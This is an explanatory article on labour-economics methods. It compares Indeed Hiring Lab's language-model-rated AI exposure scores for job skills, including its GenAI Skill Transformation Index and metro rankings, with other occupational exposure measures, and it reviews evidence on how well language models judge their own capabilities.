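# Indeed Hiring Lab's measure of AI exposure compared with other measures

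## How Hiring Lab turns job postings into an exposure score

Indeed Hiring Lab is the economic research arm of Indeed, a job-posting website. In 2023, 2024 and 2025 it published estimates of how far generative AI, software that produces text, code and images, could change the jobs on the site. Economists call these estimates measures of exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or change, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) distinguishes exposure from displacement, adoption and wage forecasts. Governments still want exposure estimates because they need some idea of whom to retrain before the effects arrive, according to *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency.

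Every exposure measure needs a unit of work small enough to rate, a rater, a standard for the ratings, and a rule for combining them into a score for a whole occupation. Changing any one of these can change which workers count as exposed. Hiring Lab's unit is the skill, an ability that an employer names in a job posting, such as "wound care" or "Java". Most other researchers start from official lists of the tasks in each occupation. Hiring Lab has always used a language model as the rater, but it has changed the standard and the combining rule with every version.

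### 2023: forty-eight families of skills

For the first version, Hiring Lab used more than 55 million US job postings from August 2022 to July 2023, in which Indeed had identified over 2,600 skills. Indeed's staff had sorted these skills into 48 families, such as "vehicle operation". The researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to rate its ability to perform the skills in each family as poor, fair, good or excellent, and then gave each skill its family's rating. They excluded licences and degrees because only a person can hold one.

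The scale has four points because the researchers did not want a neutral middle option. They had first tried a yes-or-no rating, then three-point and five-point scales, and concluded from ChatGPT's explanations that a neutral option let it avoid a definite rating, much as it does for people filling in surveys. They went through about twenty rounds to settle the wording, and small changes to it changed some of the ratings.

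A job counted as highly exposed if ChatGPT rated itself good or excellent at 80% or more of the job's skills, moderately exposed from 50% up to 80%, and less exposed below 50%. Of all postings, 19.8% were highly exposed, 45.7% moderately exposed and 34.6% less exposed. ChatGPT rated itself excellent at only four skill families (communication, language, maths and finance), good at another 16, and fair or poor at the remaining 28. Software development had the highest share of skills rated good or excellent, at more than 95%, and driving had the lowest, at 29%.

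Rating whole skill families was quick but imprecise. Almost 40% of the skills on the list, from "computer skills" to "Java", belonged to the technology family, and ChatGPT gave them all a single rating of "good". Technology skills also made up 82% of the skills in a typical software posting. If ChatGPT had rated the family "fair", software development would have dropped from above 95% to roughly 13%, well within the low band. The average posting named four skills, but software postings averaged twelve and beauty and wellness postings two, so a hairdresser's score is based on far fewer skills than a programmer's.

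### 2024: could AI replace a person at this skill?

The second version dropped the family ratings. Instead, Hiring Lab had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most advanced public model, rate more than 2,800 skills one at a time. The prompt was over 1,000 words long and came with a short definition of each skill. GPT-4o scored each skill from 1 to 5 on theoretical knowledge (how well generative AI can explain the skill), problem-solving (how well it can apply that knowledge) and physical execution. The physical scale runs from 1 for "essential" to 5 for "not necessary", so a higher score on any of the three scales means the skill is better suited to AI. Based on these three scores, GPT-4o then rated how likely generative AI was to replace a human in performing the skill, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

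Hiring Lab had the model score every skill 15 times and kept the most frequent score, or the lower one in a tie. "Data entry," for example, got a 4 on replacement in fourteen runs and a 5 in one, so its final score was 4. No other skill got a 5 in any run, so the headline finding was that none of the more than 2,800 skills was "very likely" to be replaced. The model rated replacement unlikely or very unlikely for 68.7% of the skills, possible for 28.5%, and likely for the remaining 2.8% (80 skills).

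GPT-4o rated knowledge "good" for 79.7% of skills and problem-solving "moderate" for 70.7%. It also rated a little over half of all skills as heavily dependent on physical presence. It gave "Java" a 4 for knowledge and a 3 for both problem-solving and replacement. It gave "nursing", which employers list as a skill, a 4 for knowledge but only a 2 for problem-solving, marked physical execution as essential, and rated replacement unlikely. It rated replacement possible or likely for 71% of the skills in software development postings and 32.9% of those in nursing postings.

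The researchers had noticed that the problem-solving and physical scores were strongly correlated. In the prompt, they told the model to rate problem-solving on its own if it could separate the two, and otherwise to include the physical side in the problem-solving score. A skill that requires physical work could therefore lose points for it twice.

### 2025: the GenAI Skill Transformation Index

In *AI at Work Report 2025*, Hering and Rojas (2025) tested several language models as new raters, discarded those whose answers were unstable or overconfident, and kept OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They also changed the focus of the headline measure from replacement to how far generative AI could transform the way people use a skill, and called the new measure the GenAI Skill Transformation Index (GSTI). The models still gave all four scores, but the GSTI uses only problem-solving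 and physical necessity. The theoretical knowledge score was left out because the models now do well on it for nearly every skill, so it no longer distinguishes between skills.

Each model rated all 2,884 skills 15 times at a "temperature" of 0, the setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible. Hering and Rojas pooled the 30 scores for each skill and took the most frequent, again with ties going to the lower score. For example, if GPT-4.1 gave a skill a 4 for problem-solving all 15 times and Claude gave it a 3 all 15 times, the final score would be 3. The lower score is the more cautious one on the physical scale too, where a low number means the skill has to be done physically.

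Each skill's two final scores place it in one cell of a five-by-five grid, and that cell determines the skill's category. The number of skills in each cell is in brackets.

| Problem-solving by AI | Physical presence essential | Highly necessary | Moderately necessary | Slightly necessary | Not necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional (5) | Assisted (0) | Assisted (1) | Hybrid (0) | Hybrid (1) | Full (30) |
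| Good (4) | Assisted (49) | Assisted (232) | Hybrid (134) | Hybrid (587) | Hybrid (419) |
| Moderate (3) | Minimal (550) | Minimal (347) | Assisted (33) | Assisted (188) | Assisted (42) |
| Basic (2) | Minimal (203) | Minimal (25) | Minimal (2) | Minimal (29) | Minimal (12) |
| Minimal (1) | Minimal (0) | Minimal (0) | Minimal (0) | Minimal (0) | Minimal (0) |

Minimal transformation means that people will keep using the skill much as they do now, as in patient care. In assisted transformation, AI offers generic help, such as a template or basic research, while a person still applies the skill, as in environmental law. In hybrid transformation, AI does most of the routine work and a person oversees it, as in medical coding, which turns patients' records into standard codes. Full transformation covers skills that AI could carry out from start to finish under the right conditions, such as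 image classification.

By this sorting 40% of skills fall under minimal transformation, 19% under assisted, 40% under hybrid and 1% under full.

The grid also shows that the hybrid category depends heavily on a single point of the problem-solving scale. All but one of the 1,141 hybrid skills are rated "good" for problem-solving. The 263 skills directly below them in the grid have the same range of physical demands but are rated "moderate", and these are classed as only assisted. If the models had rated every skill one point lower on problem-solving, the hybrid category would have nearly disappeared.

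The two axes are not independent. Among skills for which physical presence is essential, only 6% score "good" or better on problem-solving, compared with 89% of those for which it is unnecessary. Some of that gap is surely real, since language models are better at desk work than at physical work. But Hering and Rojas kept the foundations of the 2024 method, and if they also kept its instruction to count physical demands when rating problem-solving, part of the gap comes from the prompt.

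### From skills to postings

To account for how often employers ask for each skill, Hering and Rojas matched their ratings to more than 53.5 million US postings from May 2024 to April 2025. For each occupation, they then calculated the share of skills in its postings that fell into each category. In a typical posting, 46% of the skills are hybrid or full, 12% are assisted and 42% are minimal. When each skill on Hiring Lab's list is counted once, the hybrid or full share is slightly lower, at 41%. The two figures differ because employers ask for some skills far more often than others.

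The share is based on skill mentions and ignores working time. A skill that fills a nurse's whole shift counts the same as one that takes ten minutes, as long as the posting mentions both. Mouchel and colleagues use tasks as their unit and weight each one by an estimate of the working time it takes, which postings don't include. For its 2023 version, Hiring Lab checked whether counting only the skills employers treat as essential would change the results and found no significant difference.

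Software development and nursing score very differently on this measure. In the typical software posting, 81% of the skills are hybrid. Nine of the ten skill families that these postings mention most often are hybrid, including programming languages and frameworks, which 59% of the postings ask for. In the typical nursing posting, 68% of the skills are minimal. Nurses' exposure comes mostly from peripheral parts of the job, namely communication skills, which 23% of nursing postings mention and which count as hybrid, and administrative skills, which 14% mention. Hering and Rojas expect hospitals to use AI to free nurses' time for patients. They write that the same software output will almost certainly need fewer people, though firms that want more output may need more people.

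Hering and Rojas also sorted occupations into three groups by their combined share of hybrid and full skills. The occupations with the highest shares account for 26% of all postings and those with the lowest for 20%, which leaves 54% in a moderate group. Unlike the 2023 researchers, they do not give the percentage cutoffs between the groups. Hiring Lab says in the web version of the report that the analysis cannot measure transformation itself, only what could happen if firms built generative AI fully into their work.

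### Three versions, three questions

The yearly figures can't be read as a trend, because each year's measures something different. For software development, the 2023 figure of 95% is the share of skills that ChatGPT rated itself good or excellent at. The 2024 figure, 71%, is the share for which GPT-4o rated it possible or likely that AI could replace a person. The 2025 figure, 81%, is the share that AI could mostly perform under human supervision. The 2025 standard, "transform", is much easier to meet than the 2024 standard, "replace", and a job can meet it even if employers still need the worker. The shares of postings with high exposure, 19.8% in 2023 and 26% in 2025, aren't comparable either, for the same reason and because the cut-offs differ.

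The 2025 models still rated the likelihood of replacement, and they rated it "very likely" for 19 skills, while GPT-4o had done so for none. Problem-solving scores rose much more. In 2024, only 101 skills scored "good" and none scored "exceptional", and all 101 needed little or no physical presence. Under the 2025 grid, those 2024 scores would put fewer than 4% of skills in the hybrid category and none in the full category. The 2025 scores put 41% of skills in the two categories combined. Both figures use the same grid, so the increase does not come from the new grid.

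Hering and Rojas interpret the rise in scores as real progress in the technology. They checked whether changes to the skill definitions had caused it and found minor changes to just 11 of the 2,884. This rules out changed definitions as the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the rise comes from more capable models and how much from new raters that are more lenient.

### Scores for metro areas

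In August 2026 Hiring Lab used the GSTI to score 386 US metro areas, each a city together with its surrounding counties. The analysts were An Nguyen and Laura Ullrich, according to Sellers (2026), in *The U.S. metros where AI could reshape work the most, ranked*. The arithmetic has two steps. A sector's score is the share of its skills in the hybrid or full category, taken over the whole country. A metro area's score is the average of those sector scores, each weighted by the sector's share of local postings:

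$$\text{metro score} = \sum_{\text{sectors}} (\text{share of local postings}) \times (\text{national sector score})$$

Suppose that, nationwide, seven of every ten skills in software postings are hybrid, one is full, one is assisted and one is minimal. The software sector then scores 80. If three of every ten skills in nursing postings are hybrid, one is assisted and six are minimal, nursing scores 30. A town where half the postings are for software jobs and half are for nurses scores 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55. A town where a tenth are for software jobs and the rest are for nurses scores 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30 = 35.

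Suppose the hospital in the second town has its nurses spend most of the day on insurance paperwork, and says so in its postings. The town's score is still 35, because nursing's score of 30 is a national figure. Metro areas' scores can differ only through their mix of sectors. Programmer postings in San Jose and in Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, both get the national software score, whatever skills the employers ask for.

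The real metro area scores run from about 40 to about 60, with an average of 44. San Jose is highest at 59, followed by Seattle (57), Washington, D.C. (54), San Francisco (53) and Austin (52). The top ten also includes Lexington Park, Maryland, which has a naval air station that tests new military technology, and Huntsville, Alabama, a centre of aerospace research. Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, and Homosassa Springs, Florida, score lowest, at about 40, and many of their openings are in manufacturing, healthcare and retail. Scores vary less between metro areas than between sectors because employers in every metro area, including San Jose, also advertise for nurses, drivers and shop staff.

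The ranking uses job postings up to May 2026, but its skill ratings come from the 2025 report. The map therefore combines recent data on who is hiring with two language models' ratings, from spring 2025, of what AI could do.

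## What the other measures rate, and where they disagree

Most other exposure measures start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's public database of the tasks, skills and abilities that each occupation requires. They differ from Hiring Lab's index and from one another in what they rate, who rates it and by what standard.

A hospital's medical coding is a convenient test case. Hiring Lab's 2025 index, the GSTI, classifies it as hybrid. That classification and the ILO's score below are published, but the numbers and labels for the other three methods are invented to show how each method works.

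### Measures built from abilities and patents

*Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) introduced the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE). The index is built on the 52 abilities that O*NET uses to describe every occupation, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. The researchers took ten AI applications, including image recognition, translation, language modelling and strategy games, from those whose progress is tracked by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online jobs, judged how closely each application relates to each ability.

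An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten relatedness scores, according to *Follow the money* (2024), which compares AIOE with a measure based on AI startups. An occupation's score is a weighted average of those sums. The weights, as given in a follow-up paper, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), produce this formula:

$$A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_{ij}\qquad\qquad \text{AIOE}_k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52}A_j\,L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52}L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}$$

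Here $x_{ij}$ is the relatedness of application $i$ to ability $j$, $L_{jk}$ is the level of ability $j$ that occupation $k$ needs, and $I_{jk}$ is the importance of that ability to the occupation. Level and importance come from O*NET and are rescaled to count equally.

Suppose there were only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 6 and manual dexterity with an exposure of 2. If a medical coder's weights (level times importance) are 3 for comprehension and 1 for dexterity, the occupation scores (6 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 4 = 5. If the weights are reversed, as for a meat packer, the score drops to 3. In a real example from Seamans (2024), surgeons and meat packers both need dexterity and steady hands, but only surgeons depend heavily on reasoning and problem-solving, and meat packers rank in the 2nd percentile of AIOE.

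AIOE rates the abilities that a medical coder uses, not medical coding itself. Crowd workers judged whether an AI application was related to an ability, which is a looser question than whether AI could do the work.

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, used patents instead of crowdsourced ratings. Webb identified AI patents by keywords such as "neural network", extracted the verb–noun pairs from their titles, and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. The more pairs an occupation shares with the patents, the higher its score. Webb used 16,400 patents and 8,000 pairs, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*. Webb applied the same method to robots and ordinary software, and found low-wage jobs most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI.

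In Webb's measure, a coder's score would rise if "assign codes" appeared in both the coder's task description and an AI patent's title. A patent for "classifying records" might cover the same work but not match the wording. The ILO lists this loss of nuance among the method's weaknesses. It adds that many patented inventions never reach the market and that many AI systems have no patent. The patents Webb used also predate ChatGPT.

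### Measures built from tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked a more concrete question: could a language model at least halve the time a task takes, with no loss of quality? They counted quality as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Their material was 19,265 O*NET tasks and 2,087 broader work activities. The raters were the researchers themselves, annotators who had experience of reviewing OpenAI's models, and GPT-4. Each task got one of three labels:

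- **E0, no exposure:** a language model would not halve the time, or would lower the quality.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a language model in a plain chat window would halve the time.
- **E2, exposure through added software:** the chat window alone would not be enough, but software built on top of the model could halve the time.

Three scores follow for each occupation, depending on how much an E2 task counts:

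$$\alpha=E1\qquad\qquad\beta=E1+0.5\,E2\qquad\qquad\zeta=E1+E2$$

where $E1$ and $E2$ are the shares of the occupation's tasks with each label. In most of the results, tasks that O*NET calls "core" count twice as much as supplemental ones.

The raters had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no access to an organisation's files. Coding one short discharge note might then be E1, while coding from a long file in the hospital's database looks more like E2. If a medical coder had ten equally weighted tasks, two of them E1, five E2 and three E0, the occupation would score 0.20 on alpha, 0.45 on beta and 0.70 on zeta.

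The real averages are spread almost as widely. The average occupation scores 0.14 on alpha, 0.30 on beta and 0.46 on zeta in the human ratings, so most of the exposure depended on software that someone still had to build. The paper's best-known figures, which use beta, are that 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed.

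The half-weight for E2 is a convention, and Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can show what the weight should be. They re-rated the O*NET tasks with newer models and adjusted the results to match observed use of Claude. Their adjusted index gives fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores when E2 gets half-weight, but more when only direct exposure counts. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that ignoring the relative importance of tasks produces odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

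For the ILO, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, used a different standard: how far generative AI could automate a task, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely, with no human operator). They built the index in stages:

1. They drew a sample of 2,861 tasks from the 29,753 in Poland's official classification of occupations.
2. They surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland. Each saw 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group and rated them on a slider. After cleaning, this left 52,558 ratings.
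3. Labour-market experts reviewed 608 of the tasks. They cut a welding task from 0.43 to 0.05, and raised the drafting of a household budget from 0.37 to 0.64.
4. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 weighed the two sets of scores and proposed a final one, then extended the corrections to the other 2,253 tasks.
5. With the corrected scores as examples, a language model scored the 3,265 tasks in ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. The researchers then reviewed by hand 364 tasks whose scores had moved sharply since the ILO's 2023 index.

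The survey draws on people who know the workplace, but they often lacked direct experience of what they were rating. Half of the respondents had never used generative AI. For 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing similar work in their own jobs, because the broad groups combine very different occupations. The experts' corrections therefore matter a good deal, especially for manual work, where the survey scores were consistently higher than the experts' scores.

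An occupation's score is the unweighted average of its task scores, since ISCO-08 has no information on how important or frequent each task is. Gmyrek and colleagues sort exposed occupations into four "gradients" by the average and by how much the task scores vary. Occupations in the top group, Gradient 4, have an average of at least 0.6 that is still at least 0.5 after subtracting one standard deviation. One in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure, and 3.3% are in Gradient 4. Medical records and health information technicians, the occupation that includes medical coders, average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which puts them in Gradient 3.

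| Measure | Unit | Rater | Standard | Combining rule | Medical coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSTI | Skill in a job posting | Two language models | AI's problem-solving, and the need for physical presence | Share of skill mentions in each category | Hybrid (published) |
| Felten and colleagues | Ability | Online crowd | Relatedness to ten AI applications | Average weighted by level and importance | 5, for the occupation (illustration) |
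| Webb | Verb–noun pair in a task | None (text matching) | Overlap with AI patent titles | More overlap, higher score | A match on "assign codes" (illustration) |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Task | People and GPT-4 | Time halved at equal quality | Share of E1 tasks, plus none, half or all of E2 | E2 (illustration) |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | Task | Workers, experts and language models | Degree of possible automation | Plain average, plus spread | 0.52, for the occupation (published) |

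### Job postings or task lists?

The main advantage of postings is that they are recent. O*NET's task list for computer programmers changed little between the 2015 and 2026 releases, although the work itself changed a great deal, according to *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 750 million Chinese job ads. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve O*NET updates since 2023 that re-rated, dropped or added tasks, but published exposure scores don't change when O*NET does. Of the 774 occupations in AIOE's list, 92 have codes that no longer match O*NET's current ones, according to *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026).

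O*NET also describes American jobs, and gives each occupation a single national profile. Researchers in other countries have to match its occupations to their own classifications, and Lund and colleagues cite a Danish study that could only cover occupations with a clean match. Postings can show differences within an occupation that a national profile hides. In ads for production workers, Chen and colleagues scored the tasks' exposure to language models at about 0.48 where pay was highest and about 0.17 where it was lowest. The gap arises because the best-paid of these jobs involve quality paperwork and coordination rather than assembly. Exposure scores for Java developer ads hardly differed by experience level. Hiring Lab has the data to look for such differences in the US, but its metro scores average them out.

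Postings describe work in much less detail than O*NET does, though. The average posting in Indeed Hiring Lab's 2023 data named four skills, while O*NET lists about nineteen tasks per occupation. Pooling thousands of postings adds detail, but it can't recover work that employers rarely mention. Skill keywords also mix what a candidate must have with what the person hired will do, which Chen and colleagues keep separate. Indeed counts both "Java" and "wound care" as skills, although "Java" is closer to a requirement and "wound care" is closer to a task.

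Another problem is that postings measure hiring rather than employment. Employers advertise more often for occupations with high turnover, and some kinds of work hardly appear on job sites. In the Chinese data, sales and service work makes up 49.6% of postings but 33.9% of employment in the census, while farming makes up about a fifth of employment and almost none of the postings. The imbalance on Indeed will be different, but Hiring Lab's finding that 26% of US postings are in the most exposed group still does not mean that 26% of US workers are.

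Outsiders can't rerun Hiring Lab's calculation because Indeed's skill data are proprietary. O*NET, by contrast, is public, and Gmyrek and colleagues have released all their task-level scores for ISCO-08.

The choice of list may matter less than these arguments imply. Gmyrek and colleagues used the same model to score the short international task list and the Polish list, which is about nine times as long, and the resulting occupation scores correlated at 0.92 (1 would be a perfect correlation). This is good evidence that using a longer task list changes the scores little. It is weaker evidence about switching from tasks to skills in job ads, because both lists describe tasks in official language and the model scored them with the same examples.

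### How far the measures agree

The ILO's 2026 brief compares the measures by their correlation with wages, which is 0.54 for the Felten index, 0.42 for Eloundou's, 0.28 for the ILO's own 2023 index and 0.27 for Webb's. (The brief dates the Felten index to 2018 in its table and 2021 in its text, so it is unclear which version the 0.54 describes.) All four therefore tend to rate better-paid occupations as more exposed. An older measure by Frey and Osborne, based on experts' views in the years before generative AI, has a correlation of −0.56, so it tends to rate lower-paid occupations as more at risk.

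Webb's index and the ILO's both lean towards well-paid jobs, and their correlations with wages are almost the same, but they may still rank different occupations highly. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compares scores directly across 773 occupations. AIOE and Eloundou's GPT-4 scores correlate at 0.86, while Webb's scores have almost no correlation with either (0.03 and −0.03).

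Rai's explanation is that AIOE and Eloundou's scores mostly measure how cognitive an occupation is. AIOE correlates at 0.85 with an index of cognitive ability and at −0.91 with one of manual ability. Eloundou's scores correlate with the same indexes at 0.70 and −0.83. Webb's scores correlate with cognitive content at only 0.13. In the raw data, occupations that score higher on AIOE or Eloundou's measure also pay more, but among occupations with similar cognitive content, those that score higher pay less. Rai also found that the ten-plus AI applications behind AIOE behave almost like a single one, because one common factor accounts for about 88% of their variation. That would explain why Gmyrek and colleagues saw no major shift in the scores in a later version of AIOE adjusted for generative AI.

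A sound measure should show some of this overlap. Language models work with text and code, so desk jobs should score higher than roofing. AIOE is also an average over cognitive and physical abilities, so its close link with a cognitive-ability index is partly built in. It would be a more serious problem if the scores only identified desk jobs, but there is evidence that Eloundou's do more than that. Eloundou and colleagues compared their human-rated beta scores with the skills each occupation needs, and found that exposure rose with the importance of programming and writing and fell with the importance of science and critical thinking. All four are cognitive skills, so the scores do separate some kinds of desk work from others, at least as the raters saw them in early 2023. Webb's independence from cognitive content does not show that it is accurate either, and Rai says its validity is untested.

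Eloundou and colleagues used a regression to predict their scores from earlier measures: Webb's three indices, the 2018 forerunner of AIOE, Frey and Osborne's scores, a rating of suitability for machine learning, and measures of routine work. Together with wages, these explained between 61% and 71% of the variation across 680 occupations, depending on who had done the rating. Webb's AI index contributed little. With everything else held equal, the predicted human-rated beta score is only about 0.07 higher for an occupation at the top of that index than for one at the bottom. On Webb's robot index, it is about 0.37 lower at the top than at the bottom.

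AIOE added almost nothing in that regression, but this is compatible with Rai's correlation of 0.86. A regression shows what a measure adds once the others are included, and the robot and routine-manual scores already separate physical work from desk work. If that divide is most of what AIOE captures, it has little left to add. The two comparisons also used different versions of AIOE.

The study of Chinese job ads comes closest to testing a score built like Hiring Lab's. Chen and colleagues compiled 20,721 requirements and 44,479 tasks from the ads, and had a language model score each from 0 to 1 on how far current AI could speed up or take over the work. To choose the model, they had fourteen candidates score the same 100 entries. The exposure scores agreed closely, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical scores. But they judged each candidate against the consensus of all fourteen, so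 the test doesn't show whether the scores were accurate.

Chen and colleagues then averaged the scores by occupation and matched the occupations to US codes. The results correlate at 0.79 with AIOE, and at 0.73 and 0.77 with the human and GPT-4 versions of Eloundou's zeta score. That is substantial agreement for measures from different countries, languages and kinds of text, but only about ranking. Two indices can correlate closely and still differ widely on how many workers are exposed. Roughly 40% of the variation is also unshared.

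Another figure in the study makes the agreement less impressive. The team also scored how far each entry requires someone to be on site, and that score correlates with AIOE and Eloundou's measures at between −0.69 and −0.74. This on-site score predicts those measures almost as well as a purpose-built AI exposure score does, which fits Rai's account.

Hiring Lab has offered much less evidence of this kind. In 2023 it wrote that its assessments were "broadly consistent" with research by the Pew Research Center and the ILO, among others, but it gave no statistic and was describing the first version of its score. No one appears to have published a correlation between the GSTI and any other exposure measure. The GSTI probably correlates strongly with AIOE and with Eloundou's scores, because one of its two axes is the need for physical presence. A more demanding test would check whether the measures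 rank desk jobs alone in the same order.

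## Whether a language model can judge what language models can do

A score like Hiring Lab's would be hard to produce without a language model as the rater. For the 2025 index, two models produced about 346,000 scores, more than six times as many as the ILO collected in its survey of 1,640 people in Poland. A research team can also repeat the scoring whenever a new model comes out.

People are not obviously better judges. Half of the Polish respondents had never used generative AI. In the Eloundou study, GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators on 66% of 2,087 work activities, according to *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026).

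Models can also write out reasons for their ratings, and readers can sometimes use these to spot a doubtful rating. Indeed Hiring Lab classes medical coding as hybrid, but it quotes a model's reasoning that AI "can assist with code lookup, documentation review, and error checking", which sounds more like assisted transformation. However, the reasons are themselves generated text and may not describe what produced the score.

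### Does a model know what it can do?

When Hiring Lab asks a model to rate a skill such as "wound care" or "Java", the model predicts a suitable rating from the skill's name and definition, without attempting the skill. It learned what counts as suitable from its training text, which includes much writing about what AI can and cannot do. Much of that writing describes older systems, and none of it can include results from the finished model. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, object to exposure scores for this reason. "Priors" here are the assumptions built into a model before anyone shows it evidence.

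Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, compared such predictions with results. They asked models to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were still somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing them, although successive Claude models did improve.

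GPT-4.1, one of Hiring Lab's two raters in 2025, did badly in a second experiment. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure, and chose tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. The model could see the results of its earlier contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its predictions of success after failing, and its average profit stayed near zero.

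Hiring Lab asks its raters about generative AI in general, so they may not need to judge their own abilities accurately. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested a similar case by asking twelve models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, then asking the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". In the capability evaluation, the models predicted how well they would do in different subjects. When they had only a description, their predictions about themselves correlated with the results at 0.06, and their predictions about AI in general at 0.10. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlations rose to 0.43 and 0.40.

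The average of other models' actual results correlated with a model's own at 0.83, because models mostly do poorly on the same subjects. Asking models to predict results from a description revealed little of this pattern. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) likewise found that a model's rating of its own skill from a task description is a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance. Of all these tests, that one is closest to Hiring Lab's procedure.

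These results probably make Hiring Lab's ratings look worse than they are, because its list covers a much wider range of work than a set of test subjects does. A model needs little information about its own abilities to rate proofreading above wound care. It is less clear whether a model can tell if AI is "moderate" or "good" at a particular kind of desk work, and the size of the hybrid category depends on that distinction.

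*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found models too confident on hard tasks and not confident enough on the easiest ones, which would push the scores closer together. Overconfidence that raised every score by the same amount would do less harm, because the skills would stay in the same order. The direction of the error also varies between models. On a set of programming tasks in *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their own scores by an average of 20 percentage points, while the newer Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points.

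Models can assess their own work well in some settings. In *AutoformBench* (2026), AI agents wrote mathematics in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and then reported whether they had succeeded. Their reports were right in 2,959 of 2,969 cases. But models can also misjudge work they have finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini estimated its success rate at 77% after attempting a set of tasks, when the true rate was 22%. Hiring Lab's raters had no finished work to look at and no proof checker.

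### Fifteen runs of the same question

In Indeed Hiring Lab's 2024 study, all 15 runs gave the same theoretical knowledge score for 80.7% of skills and the same problem-solving score for 73.7%. They agreed on replacement for only 48.9% of skills and on physical execution for only 40.9%, even though every run used temperature 0. Most differences were a single point, but the physical execution scores differed by two points or more for about 17% of all skills, and for nine skills they ranged from "essential" to "not necessary".

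Taking the most frequent score removes stray answers, but it helps less when a skill is near the boundary between two categories. In the 2025 grid, a skill with "good" problem-solving counts as assisted if physical presence is "highly necessary" and as hybrid if it is "moderately necessary". Those two cells hold 366 skills, about one in eight on the list, and a one-point change in the physical score is enough to move any of them into the other category.

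Hiring Lab's 2024 results show that the same model usually gives the same answer to the same prompt. Hiring Lab took this as proof that the approach was robust, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. In 2023, ChatGPT rated itself "good" at cooking, animal handling, and maintenance and repair until the analysts added one sentence to the prompt saying that people need these skills "to perform a job". Hiring Lab concluded from ChatGPT's explanations that the model had probably been rating its ability to advise hobbyists. Running the old prompt fifteen times might well have produced the same rating for cooking each time.

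That correction was sensible because it made the question clearer. The 2024 procedure is harder to defend. The analysts reviewed the ratings, their distribution and the stated reasons, and adjusted the prompt if the results "did not meet expectations". If analysts expect nursing to score low and software to score high, and reword the prompt until this happens, the scores partly reflect what they already believed. Those beliefs may have been right, but the plausibility of the final scores is then no longer independent evidence that they are accurate, and the rewording could have removed a surprising but correct rating.

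Blandfort and Pawar guarded against this problem by choosing their prompts on one part of the data and reporting results from another. Hiring Lab could likewise tune its prompt on a few hundred skills, then publish the ratings of all the others without changing the prompt again.

### Swapping the rater

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 label the same O*NET tasks using the Eloundou rubric, which is based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Their labels matched on only 57% to 73% of tasks, and mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, according to a summary in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026). Claude rated accountants as highly exposed and Gemini rated them much lower, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. One model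 put 3% of occupations in the high-risk group, while another put 51% there.

(The range of 14% to 51% appears in two different senses. Yin's own opinion piece, IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), calls it the share of occupations with "high direct exposure", but the working paper's abstract describes the 3.6-fold gap as one in mean exposure.)

Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores to compare how labour market outcomes changed over time for more exposed and less exposed workers or places. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect of exposure varied 2.4-fold depending on which model supplied the scores. For counties, one model's scores gave a statistically significant negative effect on employment, while another's gave a positive effect too small to distinguish from zero.

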